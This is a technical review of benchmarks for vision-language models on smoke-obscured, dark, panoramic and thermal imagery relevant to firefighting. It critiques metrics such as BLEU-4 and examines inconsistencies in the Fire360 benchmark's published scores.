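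One of Fire360's reference captions is "Responder breaks glass to access burning room". Calculating BLEU-4 for this caption and two others gives:

| Caption | Is it correct? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Responder breaks glass to access burning room | Yes | 1.00 |
| Responder cleans glass to access burning room | No | 0.64 |
| Firefighter smashes a window to get into the room on fire | Yes | 0 |

In the second caption, the shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4. Their product is 0.171, whose fourth root is 0.64. This score is well above the 0.341 that Tiwari and colleagues report for the model GLaMM-7B, even though the caption names the wrong action. The third caption is right but has no four-word run in common with the reference, so one of its shares is zero, which makes the product zero. Some versions of BLEU-4 add a small number to avoid exact zeros, but the score would still be very low.

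BLEU-4 does no better on real captions. In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators accepted or corrected 1,144 descriptions that six recent models wrote of short videos. A randomly chosen accepted description had a higher BLEU-4 score than a randomly chosen corrected one about 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. In *GroundCap* (2025), which concerns single images, none of seven automatic scores correlated more strongly than 0.2 with people's ratings.

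A better method is to break each caption into facts, such as who acted, what they did and to what, and score each fact separately. In *DualFact+* (2026), a study of instructional videos, such scores agreed with human judgement better than standard scores did. The best correlation was still only 0.429, so an automatic fact check does not replace an instructor. Testers can check any automatic score with a method from *BEiTScore* (2026), changing only the action verb in correct captions and seeing whether the score falls. For firefighting, they could change "opens the valve" to "closes the valve".

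The number of errors people record also depends on how they read the captions. In the study by Khedia and colleagues, annotators recorded mistakes about camera movement in 2.7% of captions when they judged a summary of the whole clip, but in 12.8% when they judged the description of each short stretch. Some of the increase came from the form, which had a field for the camera only in the second case. But annotators also recorded every other kind of error 1.5 to 2.8 times as often. An instructor marking captions of a smoke-filled drill should therefore go through the clip in short stretches.

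The number of errors is also a poor guide to how serious they are. Annotators corrected 47.4% of Qwen3.8-27B's summaries and 41.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But if only corrections of at least 16 words are counted, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, at 16.0% against Qwen3.8-27B's 12.0%. Length is only a rough measure of seriousness, since a one-word correction, such as changing "open" to "closed", can fix a serious error.

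### Judging whether a procedure is safe

In Fire360's safety task, the model labels a picture or clip "safe" or "unsafe" and gives a reason. For example, when asked about a firefighter's use of a ladder, it should answer "Unsafe: The responder lacks a second point of contact." Tiwari and colleagues score the answers against a checklist that instructors validated.

A score based on the label alone can reward a wrong reason. If a model correctly labels a scene "unsafe" but gives a loose gas mask as the reason when the mask is sealed, an instructor who relied on that answer would correct the wrong thing. The label and the reason should therefore have separate scores. Missed violations and false alarms should too, because a model that labels everything unsafe never misses a violation.

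A model can also misjudge safety because it misreads the image or because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Vo and colleagues separated these two causes of error for animals and landmarks. A tester can separate them here by first asking how many of the firefighter's hands are on the ladder. If the model counts correctly but misjudges whether the climb is safe, it probably lacks the safety rule. If smoke hides the hands, both "safe" and "unsafe" are guesses, so the test needs "cannot tell" as a third option.

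### How much the image contributed

Whatever the task, a score on degraded images means little without two others: the score on clean images and the score with no image at all. Saxena and colleagues combine the three as follows:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy on degraded images

visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image baseline

relative corruption error = accuracy drop ÷ visual gain × 100%

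Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with the images and 42.0% without them, a visual gain of 48.2 points. The worst of the 133 kinds and levels of damage lowered its accuracy by 30.2 points to 60.0%, and 42.0 points of that remaining accuracy were available without the images. The relative corruption error is 30.2 ÷ 48.2, or 63%, so the damage removed almost two-thirds of what the images contributed. This damage was only a strong enlargement of the picture, which image software could easily apply before the picture reaches a model.

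At a relative corruption error of 100%, the model does no better than it would without the image, and above 100% it does worse. The measure becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B had a visual gain of 7.1 points and a worst drop of 7.4, so its relative corruption error passed 100%. That difference is only one or two questions.

The no-image baseline can also mislead. A model that replies "I see no image" instead of guessing gets a low baseline score, which inflates its visual gain. Saxena and colleagues asked for only a single letter, which makes such replies less likely. A tester could also send a plain grey picture or a picture of a different scene instead of no image.

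The accuracy drop understates how many answers change, because answers that improve by luck cancel out answers that get worse. With mild damage on MMMU-Pro, 2.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.7% from wrong to right. The average drop was therefore only about 0.4 points, although nearly 4% of answers had changed. Detecting these changes requires comparing the result for each question with the result for its clean version.

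### Severity levels and averages

VLM-RobustBench has 133 settings, made up of 42 graded alterations at three levels each and seven simple alterations. It tested 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, each on 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The main averages exclude two models that write long reasoning before they answer.

Strong darkening lowered scores by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 8.1 for mild glass blur. The small loss does not show that models work reliably in the dark, because this darkening multiplies the brightness by 0.1 and adds no sensor noise. Strong shot noise, which real dark photographs also contain, lowered scores by 5.1 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 12.9 for Gemma 3.

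Even within one kind of damage, higher severity did not always lower scores more. Glass blur lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by 7.0 points at the mild level, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at strong. The setting that increases with severity is the amount of smoothing, which may partly remove the jagged edges created by shuffling the pixels. Across all models and graded alterations, the drop shrank at least once as severity increased in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.

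Saxena and colleagues attribute these reversals to the models rather than to chance, because they held the image damage constant and turned off randomness in the answers. This rules out variation between runs, but not luck in the choice of questions. One question on MMBench is worth about 0.12 points, and most mild damage lowered scores by less than a point, so a different sample of questions could reverse many of the smaller differences. The glass blur result is harder to explain by the choice of questions, because the drop also shrank at each step in the InternVL3.5 models.

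Severity levels should be based on physical measurements where possible, such as visibility in metres or the amount of light remaining. A model that passes at level 3 may still fail at level 1, so a tester has to run every level.

Averaging over conditions is risky because it can hide a large drop in one of them. Qwen3-VL-8B's mean relative corruption error over all 133 settings on MMBench was 5.2%, which corresponds to a drop of about 2.5 points. The drop in the worst setting was twelve times as large. The average also depends on which conditions the researchers included. Ten of the 42 graded alterations change colour or tone and none of the 42 adds smoke, so the mean doesn't represent the conditions a fire crew works in. If a single figure is necessary, the tester should weight each condition by how often the crew will meet it and report the result for the worst condition alongside the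 average.

### Repeated trials and reworded questions

A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, because most systems choose each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Tiwari and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, which allows its answers to vary, so a single run gives only one sample of its behaviour.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in 18 models, including some of the newest. Its 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for most people. They form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, wording or the layout of the picture but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

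They used the six answers to calculate the probability that four picked at random would all be right. If c of the six are right, this probability is C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A model that is right five times out of six has an accuracy of 83%, but this probability is only 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The score for the family is the product of the probabilities for its four questions, which is the probability that all 16 answers are right.

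The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average family score was 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest, 92.4%. If errors fell at random, an accuracy of 97% would give a family score of only 0.97 to the power of 16, or 61%. The real scores are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

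The variants mattered as much as the repeats. Among the 12 best models, 61–85% of the question families with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four questions, so a tester who asked only one version would often have missed the problem.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to misreading the picture, and partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures they examined. Extra reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When they lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3.1 on vision. More reasoning would probably not help a model that has misread a smoky picture either.

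These figures overstate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But they did not degrade the pictures, and a model that is inconsistent about mugs in clear view could well be worse in smoke. They also counted refusals as failures, which is fair for easy questions but would wrongly penalize a justified "cannot tell".

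A useful variant in a smoke test is a question with the opposite answer. If smoke covers the exit door, the right answer to "Is the exit door visible?" is no, and the right answer to "Is smoke hiding the exit door?" is yes. A model that always answers "no" cannot get both right. Video frames half a second apart can also serve as variants, as long as someone checks that the answer has not changed. For localization, *InstanceBench* (2026) describes the same object in different ways and reports the lowest resulting IoU, along with a pass mark that the model must reach for every description.

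### Controls

Any test of a VLM on degraded images should include these controls:

- Paired clean images: ask each question about a clean version of the same view, and count the answers that change in each direction.
- No image: ask the same questions without the picture to measure the language prior.
- Fixed prompts: keep the wording, the layout of options and the marking rules the same in all conditions, and repeat a sample in a second layout.
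- Repeated runs: ask each question several times at the temperature that the finished system will use, and include reworded and reversed versions.
- Results by severity: report every level of every degradation separately, with the number of questions at each.

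## The Fire360 test on firefighter training video

Fire360 appears to be the only public question set on real footage of building fires. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, looked for another and found none. Fire360 has real smoke and questions written by experts, but it has no paired clean images and no baseline in which models answer without seeing the images. Some of its published scores are also hard to reconcile with each other.

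### Recording and labelling the footage

Tiwari and colleagues, from the University of Illinois Urbana–Champaign and the Illinois Fire Service Institute, filmed scheduled drills at a single US training institute. The 228 videos total 50 hours and average about 13 minutes each. Going by the published percentages, 100 were filmed indoors, 65 outdoors at night and 63 outdoors by day. Some of the footage is from a firefighter's viewpoint and some from an onlooker's. The camera records in every direction, so it captures what happens behind the crew as well as in front. The videos show no civilians or real emergencies.

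Tiwari and colleagues worked with 12 instructors to choose eight kinds of action that matter for safety, such as breaking a window and operating a hose. Annotators marked when each action started and ended. They drew boxes around equipment and noted its material, how much of it was hidden and whether fire had damaged it. One sample record describes a plastic and metal helmet that is "heavily occluded" and already changed by heat. Annotators also recorded hazards such as a collapsed ceiling and graded the smoke from 1 to 5.

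The smoke grades are the annotators' judgements. A grade of 4 does not correspond to a known visibility in metres, so another team could not reproduce the conditions with a smoke machine or a simulation.

Tiwari and colleagues report agreement between annotators as kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The κ values for agreement between annotators range from 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.87 means they agreed on 93.5% of the items.

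That is high, but it doesn't show that the answer to each question is visible in the frame. The annotators could watch the whole video, whereas a model answering a question gets a single frame. Two annotators who saw a ladder before smoke covered it will agree that it is there, even if the frame shows only smoke.

The benchmark divides the videos into 137 for training, 45 for validation (adjusting a model during development) and 46 for testing, with a similar mix of smoke, lighting and procedures in each group. All the published results are zero-shot, meaning the models had no training on examples of the tasks. Frames from one video share a room, a crew and often the same smoke, so a hundred frames from 46 videos provide less independent evidence than a hundred separate scenes.

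### Four tasks and their results

The preprint covers a few models per task, and the project page later added more. The table lists scores from both sources for four of the five tasks, all except TOR (the search for fire-damaged objects).

| Task | Models, best first | People | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | GPT-4o 53.8%, LLaVA-v1.5-13B 50.3%, InstructBLIP 48.6%, Kosmos-2.5 47.5%, Qwen-VL 47.2%, BLIP-2 42.7% | 91.4% | Exact match |
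| Captioning | GLaMM-7B 0.341, SwinBERT 0.315, ProgressCaptioner 0.288 | 0.85 | BLEU-4 |
| Localization | OWLv2 39.8%, Grounding DINO 38.4%, YOLO-World 36.5% | 85.2% | Mean IoU |
| Safety judgement | Claude 3 Sonnet 33.0%, Qwen-VL 32.5%, GPT-4o 28.9%, Llama-Guard-3-8B 27.4% | 94.6% | Checklist accuracy |

In the question-answering task, one sample question about a firefighter on a ladder is "Is three-point contact maintained?" The expected answer is "Yes, one hand, both feet on rungs." Exact match would reject almost any rewording of this answer, so part of the gap between models and people could come from wording, depending on how many questions have answers like this and how people gave their answers.

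In the captioning task, a model receives a 10-to-20-second clip and describes what the firefighters are doing, for example "Responder breaks glass to access burning room". Tiwari and colleagues report that models write generic captions and confuse actions that look alike but belong to different procedures.

The human score of 0.85 on this task is surprisingly high. A person who wrote the sample caption word for word but ended it with "building" instead of "room" would get a BLEU-4 of 0.81, because the shares of matching one- to four-word sequences would be 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. To average 0.85, people must have reproduced most of the reference captions almost exactly. Experts describing a clip freely would be unlikely to do that, so they may have used a fixed vocabulary or a template that the models didn't have. The gap between 0.341 and 0.85 would then partly measure familiarity with that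 vocabulary or template.

In the localization task, the target might be a helmet, a hose or an SCBA (the air tank and mask a firefighter carries). Grounding DINO, a detector that takes an image and a short phrase and returns boxes, had a mean IoU of 68.2% in clear scenes and 22.9% in poor visibility. Its overall score was 38.4%, which fits those two figures if about a third of the objects were in clear scenes and the rest in poor visibility.

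However, the clear and smoky frames show different scenes, so the 45.3-point drop may partly reflect smaller or more crowded objects in the smoky frames. The result is also weak evidence about VLMs, because Tiwari and colleagues left Qwen-VL, LLaVA and BLIP-2 out of this task, considering them unable to draw boxes natively. Newer VLMs can draw boxes, as Qwen3.5-9B did in *Beyond Answering*, so a tester could now run the same task on them.

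In the safety task, a model might be asked "Is the PPE intact?", referring to personal protective equipment. The expected answer is "Unsafe: Mask unsealed." Guessing between "safe" and "unsafe" would be right about half the time if the two were equally common. Scores around 30% therefore suggest that the checklist also requires the right reason, or that the models were strongly biased towards the wrong label.

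Llama-Guard-3-8B's score is odd because Meta built the model to flag harmful chat messages, and it accepts only text. The project page does not describe how the model received the scene. If it worked from a written description, its score depends on who or what wrote that description. If it received only the question, its 27.4% is in effect a no-image baseline, which GPT-4o beat by only 1.5 points with the image.

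The safety scores also don't separate failures to see from failures to know the rules, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute errors to both. Some of their questions could help to distinguish the two, because the question-answering task and the safety checklist both cover three-point contact.

### What flattening the panorama does

A 360-degree camera records a sphere of directions, which an equirectangular image flattens into a rectangle, as some world maps do with the globe. Every row of pixels has the same width, but rows near the top and bottom cover smaller circles, so the picture is stretched sideways by a factor of 1/cos φ at an angle φ above or below the horizon. The factor is 1 at the horizon and 2 at 60 degrees, and grows without limit towards the point directly overhead or underfoot. Tiwari and colleagues put the extra distortion near the top and bottom at about 70%, which the formula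 gives at 54 degrees.

The people closest to the camera can be the most distorted. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the floor and a casualty lies 5 metres away, the casualty is 17 degrees below the horizon and looks only about 4% too wide. At a distance of 1 metre, the angle is 56 degrees and the casualty looks 80% too wide.

A rectilinear view avoids most of this by showing part of the scene as an ordinary camera would. Tiwari and colleagues used views 90 degrees wide. With these views, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions rose from 53.8% to 62.4%, and the other models also did better.

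The gain may come from extra detail as much as from straighter shapes. At GPT-4o's input width of 512 pixels, a full panorama has 1.4 pixels per degree horizontally, while the centre of a 90-degree rectilinear view has about 4.5. An exit sign 30 centimetres wide and 5 metres away would be about 5 pixels wide in the panorama and 15 in the rectilinear view. To separate the two causes, a tester could blur the rectilinear view until it has no more detail than the panorama and ask the same questions again.

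Someone also has to choose which way the view faces. Six 90-degree views cover the whole scene, like the faces of a cube, and only one or two may contain the ladder in question. If the tester picks a view that shows the ladder, the model gets help it would not have on a crew's camera. Giving the model all six views makes the comparison fairer but leaves it more images to search.

Resolution also complicates newer tests. In *360° Image Perception with MLLMs* (2026; MLLM is another name for a VLM), people could explore each scene by turning the view with a mouse, while some models received the image at a resolution of only 336 or 224 pixels. At 336 pixels across, a full panorama has less than one pixel per degree, so the exit sign in the example would be about three pixels wide. A low score at that resolution shows that the complete system fails, but not whether the language model would understand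 a panorama it received in full detail.

### Checking the published scores

The public release contains only 100 questions, 50 multiple-choice and 50 free-text. With so few questions, a score of 53.8% has a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-4o's 3.5-point lead over LLaVA could easily be luck, and its 11.1-point lead over BLIP-2 is also uncertain. The 37.6-point gap between GPT-4o and people is much too large for sampling error to explain.

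It is harder to judge whether the gain from rectilinear views is real, because that depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If nine answers improved and none got worse, chance would be unlikely to explain the gain. If 20 improved and 11 got worse, the net gain would still be nine, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Several models improved, which makes a real effect more likely.

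Zhao and colleagues found a more basic problem when they examined the release in 2026. None of the 100 questions is linked to a video, frame or time, so nobody outside the original team can tell which picture belongs to which question. The reported scores also don't fit the number of questions. One run on 100 questions can produce 53% or 54% but not 53.8%, nor can it produce the other three models' scores in the preprint or the human score.

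The scores could still be correct, since averaging over ten runs or using a larger set of questions could produce such decimals. Tiwari and colleagues call the released questions sample prompts, so they may have scored the models on others. The published files don't show which explanation is right.

The answer key is also skewed toward the first option, which is correct in 25 of the 50 released multiple-choice questions. The fourth option is never correct. A program that always chose the first option would score 50% on these questions. The six models in the question-answering task scored between 42.7% and 53.8%. If the scored questions resemble the released ones, these results are weak evidence that the models used the images at all. Shuffling the options and running the questions without images would test this.

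#### The average gap across conditions

Tiwari and colleagues also break down the question-answering results by smoke and light, and report an average gap of 57.2 points between GPT-4o and people, which is 19.6 points more than the overall gap. The average weights every condition equally, whereas the overall gap weights every question equally. If both figures are right, a large majority of the questions must come from conditions in which GPT-4o did relatively well.

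The conference poster gives some idea of the mix of degraded and clearer scenes. On it, Tiwari and colleagues report accuracy of about 27% for GPT-4o and 86% for people on degraded scenes, a gap of 59 points. If half of all questions came from degraded scenes, GPT-4o would need 80.6% on the other half to reach 53.8% overall, and people would need 96.8% to reach 91.4%. Both scores are plausible for clearer images.

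The overall score depends heavily on the choice of scenes. If 80% of the questions came from degraded scenes, GPT-4o would score about 38% overall instead of 54%, with the same accuracy in each condition. The results by condition are therefore more useful than the total, provided the number of questions is reported for each.

The number of questions matters most for the worst scenes. On the poster, accuracy in heavy smoke is 6.1% for the model and 81.3% for people. If the model's figure comes from a single run, there must have been at least 33 questions, with two answered correctly, and 33 would be a third of the public set for one condition. If there were fewer questions, the figure must be an average over several runs.

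#### Scores below guessing

An accuracy of 6.1% is also suspiciously low. Half the questions in the released set are multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing on a set divided the same way would score about 12.5% even if every free-text answer were wrong. The preprint's figure for the most degraded scenes, 9.8%, is below this level too.

A model can score below guessing for several reasons, and they have very different consequences for a fire crew:

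- It may confidently describe things that aren't there. The poster gives this explanation, that models "hallucinate objects in occluded regions", and it would be dangerous.
- It may answer "I cannot tell because of the smoke". Exact-match marking would count this as wrong, although it may be the best answer available.
- It may give the right answer in different words, which exact match also rejects.

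An instructor can't distinguish these cases from the percentage alone, but could do so by reading the answers, which would take less than an hour for a few dozen questions.

#### Conflicting drops

The published figures for the performance drop also differ. In the preprint's conclusion, the drop is up to 52.3% for models and 3–5% for people. On the poster, models fall from 97% on clean data to 6% in smoke, a drop of 91 points. Both figures could be right if the clean data come from a different test, but then the larger drop would partly reflect harder questions.

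People scored 81.3% in heavy smoke, 10.1 points below their overall score of 91.4%, which also includes smoky scenes. A drop of 3–5% must therefore refer to milder conditions or to some other comparison.

No published correction clears this up. The abstract in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, gives the same number of videos and the same human score on TOR as the preprint. The project page by Tiwari and colleagues repeats the preprint's main scores and adds the newer entries beside them.

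The direction of the result is still believable because models scored far below people on all four tasks, and Grounding DINO's results don't depend on the question set that Zhao and colleagues examined. But the size of the gap in smoke is uncertain, and neither 6.1% nor 53.8% is a reliable estimate of how often a model would be right on footage from a fire crew's own camera.

### Old models and no newer results

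All the models that Tiwari and colleagues tested date from 2021 to 2025. LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and BLIP-2 are from 2023, and GPT-4o, which the team ran in May 2025, came out in 2024. The scores show how those systems performed on difficult footage, but a fire service in late 2026 can't use them to determine how a current model would do.

Nobody appears to have published later results on Fire360. Zhao and colleagues, who came closest, tested 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on wildfire tasks. They had planned to use Fire360 as their only task on structure fires but withdrew it before running any model because they could not match the questions to the frames.

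*SAFIRE* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark with questions about fire and smoke, but it doesn't replace Fire360. It tested ten configurations of open models on about 193,000 multiple-choice questions, using 9,700 images that range from house fires to barbecues and volcanoes. Average accuracy was 61.9% overall and 61.6% on house fires. The models scored 90.3% on recognising whether people were present, but only 57.6% on questions about position and 42.9% on how things were arranged relative to each other. A search crew relying on such a model could learn that someone is in a room but look in the wrong place.

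These scores are uncertain too. An AI model wrote the SAFIRE questions and answers, and other models checked them before people reviewed the disputed ones. People who evaluated a sample of 2,800 judged 87.1% of the annotations correct, so a perfect model could lose marks on roughly one question in eight. Most of the images are also ordinary photographs of fires, and the results don't separate clear views from smoke-obscured ones.

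Running Fire360 on current models would take more work than sending images to them through an API. The videos are public, so a team could select frames from the 46 test videos, write new questions with instructors and record which frame each question refers to. It could then shuffle the answer options and add controls that the original results lack, such as a no-image baseline. Where the camera and the object have not moved, clear frames from the same drill could serve as approximate clean versions of the degraded frames.

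## Tests in low light, on thermal images and on wildfire smoke

A wrong answer on Fire360 can come from smoke, darkness, a stretched panorama or unfamiliar equipment, and the score does not show which. Tests of a single condition make the cause easier to find. Researchers published such tests for darkness, thermal images and wildfire smoke in 2025 and 2026. The newest closed models they tested are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, from late 2025, so the scores do not cover the best models of late 2026.

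### Low light

Park and colleagues built DarkQA from three-dimensional scans of 52 indoor scenes, mainly rooms in homes. They recorded a walk through each scene, took 3,911 frames and had a program generate about 9,400 questions. The scans come with object labels and exact distances, so the program could work out each answer by rule, without relying on a VLM that might make mistakes. The questions are of five types:

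- Room type, such as bedroom or bathroom.
- Room use, such as "I want to sleep, is this room suitable for this?"
- Object presence, such as "Is there a cushion in the image?"
- Object colour.
- Closest object.

The program skipped questions whose answers would be unclear. For example, it included a question about the closest object only if that object was closer than the next one by a minimum distance.

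Each frame comes in normal light and at five levels of darkness, with and without sensor noise. The models choose from a short list of answers, and random guessing would get 33.4% right.

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o (2024) and six open models from the LLaVA, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families (2024 and 2025). They graph the models' accuracy at each light level but don't tabulate it. GPT-4o did best at every level, but all the models got worse as the light fell. Park and colleagues warn that accuracies of 30–35% at the two darkest levels amount to guessing. At the darkest level, some models did worse than GPT-4 did when given only the text of the questions.

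Dimming lowered accuracy even without noise, and adding noise lowered it further. The absence of noise may partly explain why darkening did so little harm in VLM-RobustBench, though the two benchmarks also use different questions.

#### Default answers in the dark

Park and colleagues examined the errors of one open model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, at the darkest level. It missed objects that were present 89.4% of the time, but wrongly reported absent objects only 5.0% of the time. If half the questions were about present objects, its accuracy would be 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. DarkQA has no questions about people, but a model with the same error rates for people would report most occupied rooms as empty.

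On other questions, the model overused one answer. It answered "living room" to 67.0% of the room questions, although only 32.4% of the rooms were living rooms. It answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, although only 15.0% of the objects were black. The pixels of a red fire extinguisher in an unlit corridor can reasonably be described as black, but the correct answer is still "red". Across the models, colour and room type were the only two question types on which accuracy fell below that of text-only GPT-4.

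GPT-4o's score fell less on the free-text questions that people also answered, from 75.0% in normal light to 72.4% at a ΔEV of 4 and 66.8% at 7.5. People's scores fell much more. These questions concern a whole walk through a home rather than a single frame, so the model may have had several chances to see an object. Park and colleagues give no text-only score for these questions, so it is unclear how much of the 66.8% came from the images.

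#### Brightening the image first

Park and colleagues used neural networks that enhance dark photographs to brighten images before the model received them. One of these networks, DarkIR, raised accuracy at the two darkest levels but lowered it at the three milder ones. None of the networks restored accuracy to its level in normal light.

Brightening every image would therefore make a robot do worse in a dim room and better in a nearly black one. Switching the enhancer on only below a certain light level would be safer, but a tester would have to find that level for each camera and model. Park and colleagues suspect that the enhancers suit only certain levels of darkness.

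### Reading temperatures from thermal images

Thermal cameras avoid the need for light, but they give the model an unfamiliar kind of picture. Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *ThermEval*, a benchmark from February 2026, tested 25 models on 55,895 questions about thermal images. Some of the images come from two existing collections of street scenes. The others are about 1,000 new pictures of 35 adults in offices, parks and similar places, with a measured temperature for every pixel. The seven tasks are:

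1. Tell a thermal image from an ordinary one.
2. Do the same after a change of colour scheme.
3. Count the people.
4. Find the colour scale and read its highest and lowest temperatures.
5. Judge which of two people has the warmer forehead, chest or nose, or rank these parts for one person.
6. Estimate the temperature at given coordinates, at a marked pixel or for a part of the body.
7. Estimate the temperature of a body part from 2, 6 and 10 feet away.

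The first three tasks account for 40,000 of the questions, while only about 7,000 ask for a temperature. An average over all questions would therefore mostly measure whether a model can recognise a thermal image and count people.

Thermal images are easy to recognise because almost any part of the picture is enough to identify them. They lack ordinary texture and shadows, and many have striking false colours. Most recent models scored between 96% and 100% on this task, about the same as people.

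To read a temperature, a model has to find the right spot, judge its colour, match that colour to a place on the scale and convert that place into a number. On a scale from 20 to 40 °C, for example, a colour three-quarters of the way up means 35 °C. InternVL3-38B, an open model from 2025, read the ends of the scale perfectly, but its readings at a marked pixel were wrong by an average of 3.63 °C, so the errors must come from the other steps.

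The table gives accuracy for the comparisons and average error for the temperatures. It includes results for Qwen2.5-VL-8B, a 2025 model, before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the tasks).

| Task | InternVL3-38B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two people | 48% | 57% | 74% | 44% | 58% | 84% |
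| Rank one person's body parts | 41% | 63% | 61% | 32% | 56% | 54% |
| Temperature at coordinates | 2.97 °C | 3.47 °C | 1.94 °C | 3.21 °C | 1.58 °C | Not tested |
| Temperature at a marked pixel | 3.63 °C | 3.26 °C | 1.86 °C | 2.88 °C | 1.55 °C | 2.73 °C |
| Temperature of a body part | 1.51 °C | 2.32 °C | 1.47 °C | 2.14 °C | 1.03 °C | 2.04 °C |
| Body part from 2 feet | 0.89 °C | 1.47 °C | 1.00 °C | 1.26 °C | 0.53 °C | 1.23 °C |
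| Body part from 10 feet | 0.98 °C | 2.66 °C | 0.90 °C | 0.87 °C | 0.61 °C | 1.22 °C |

Random guessing would score 50% on the comparison of two people and 17% on the ranking. The comparison has only 155 questions, so its margin of error is about 8 points, and several of the models may have done no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro clearly did better than chance, and it also estimated temperatures more accurately than people did.

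The pictures in ThermEval show people in everyday surroundings, where temperatures vary little, so an error of 2 °C can be a sizeable part of the range. If a scale spans 20 degrees, 2 °C is a tenth of it. A tenth of a firefighting camera's scale from 0 to 500 °C would be 50 degrees, which could matter a great deal to someone about to open a door. ThermEval contains no fires, so it does not show whether errors grow with the scale.

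#### Counting people and changing the colours

InternVL3-38B had an average error of 2.93 when counting people in one set of street scenes, compared with 1.73 for human annotators. Nearly all the model's errors were undercounts. Its average error was 0.48 on the other set, which came from raised street cameras. The smaller InternVL3-8B often answered "11" when it failed to determine the number.

Changing the colour scheme made some older models much worse at recognising thermal images. On the first set of street scenes, LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, recognised 98% of thermal images in magma, a purple-to-yellow scheme, but only 23% in grey and 13% in spring, a pink-and-yellow scheme. It had apparently learned to associate thermal images with certain colours. InternVL3-38B recognised all of them in every scheme.

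Every picture in this task is thermal, so a model that always answers "thermal" would score 100%. BLIP-2, from 2023, scored 93% and 98% on the task's two image sets, but only 43% and 53% when the task also included ordinary photographs. Models only have to identify the type of image, so the task does not test whether a new colour scheme makes them misread temperatures.

#### Answering with normal body temperature

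Some models gave a plausible temperature without reading it from the image. Shrivastava and colleagues found that MiniCPM-V 2.6 and InternVL3-8B sometimes answered with a fixed value such as 37 °C, which is normal inside the body but usually too high for skin. In one example image, the temperature inside the annotators' outlines of a body part averaged about 32.2 °C, so an answer of 37 °C would be almost 5 degrees too high.

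Giving the same fixed answer could also explain LLaVA-1.5's results at different distances. Its answers were on average 3.9 °C too high at 2 feet and 5.5 °C too high at 10 feet, and they were almost never too low. A fixed answer would produce this pattern if the camera's readings fell with distance, as they tend to when a pixel covers both skin and cooler surroundings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average overestimate also grew over the same distances, from 0.7 to 2.6 °C. Gemini 3 Pro's average answer changed less, from 0.4 °C too low to 0.7 °C too high.

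A model with this habit could report a normal temperature for an overheated firefighter or a dangerously cold casualty. Tests need to include such cases, because a model that always gives the same answer can look fairly accurate on healthy people.

#### What extra instructions and training changed

Explaining thermal imaging in the prompt did little to improve temperature readings. At 2 feet, the error of the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3 rose from 1.01 to 2.04 °C. Qwen2.5-VL's score for recognising thermal images of street scenes rose from 71% to 96% with the explanation. But it scored 99% with a short prompt in the main results, so the explanation may have helped less than that increase suggests.

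Fine-tuning worked better, roughly halving Qwen2.5-VL's temperature errors in task 6 and reducing its counting error on the first set of street scenes from 3.55 to 1.85 people. Shrivastava and colleagues divided the questions into three groups, balanced by task, to test the model on questions it had not trained on. They do not describe keeping all the pictures of one person in the same group, so the model may have trained on pictures of the people it was later tested on.

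The researchers also altered the colours of a forehead, chest or nose to make it appear 1 to 3 °C warmer or cooler. A model that read the colours should be about equally accurate after any shift. The fine-tuned model's error grew from 1.28 to 2.28 °C as the shift rose from 1 to 3 °C warmer, and from 1.42 to 3.00 °C as it rose from 1 to 3 °C cooler. This suggests that the model had partly learned typical skin temperatures rather than how to read the scale.

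### Colour and thermal images together

Fire crews and drones often carry both colour and thermal cameras. In *RGB-Th-Bench*, Moshtaghi, Khajavi and Pajarinen (2025) tested 19 models in March 2025 on 29 pairs of colour and thermal pictures. Most pairs show buildings or industrial equipment with possible faults, such as leaks, poor insulation or overheating.

The benchmark covers 14 skills, with four yes/no questions per skill for each pair, or 1,624 questions in total. Seven skills use only the colour picture and seven use both, so a tester can check whether a model that fails with the thermal picture could understand the scene in colour. Moshtaghi and colleagues report that even the strongest models struggled with the thermal questions, and that their ability with ordinary pictures limited how well they did.

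They score each question separately and also give a stricter score, which counts a skill as passed only if all four answers are right. Guessing would get 50% on the first score and 6.25% on the second. In one example, GPT-4o correctly answered that a picture had no temperature scale and accepted the right order of colours from cold to hot, but it failed the skill because it also accepted two wrong orders. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered all four questions correctly. With only 29 pairs, each pass or fail changes a skill's score by 3.4 points.

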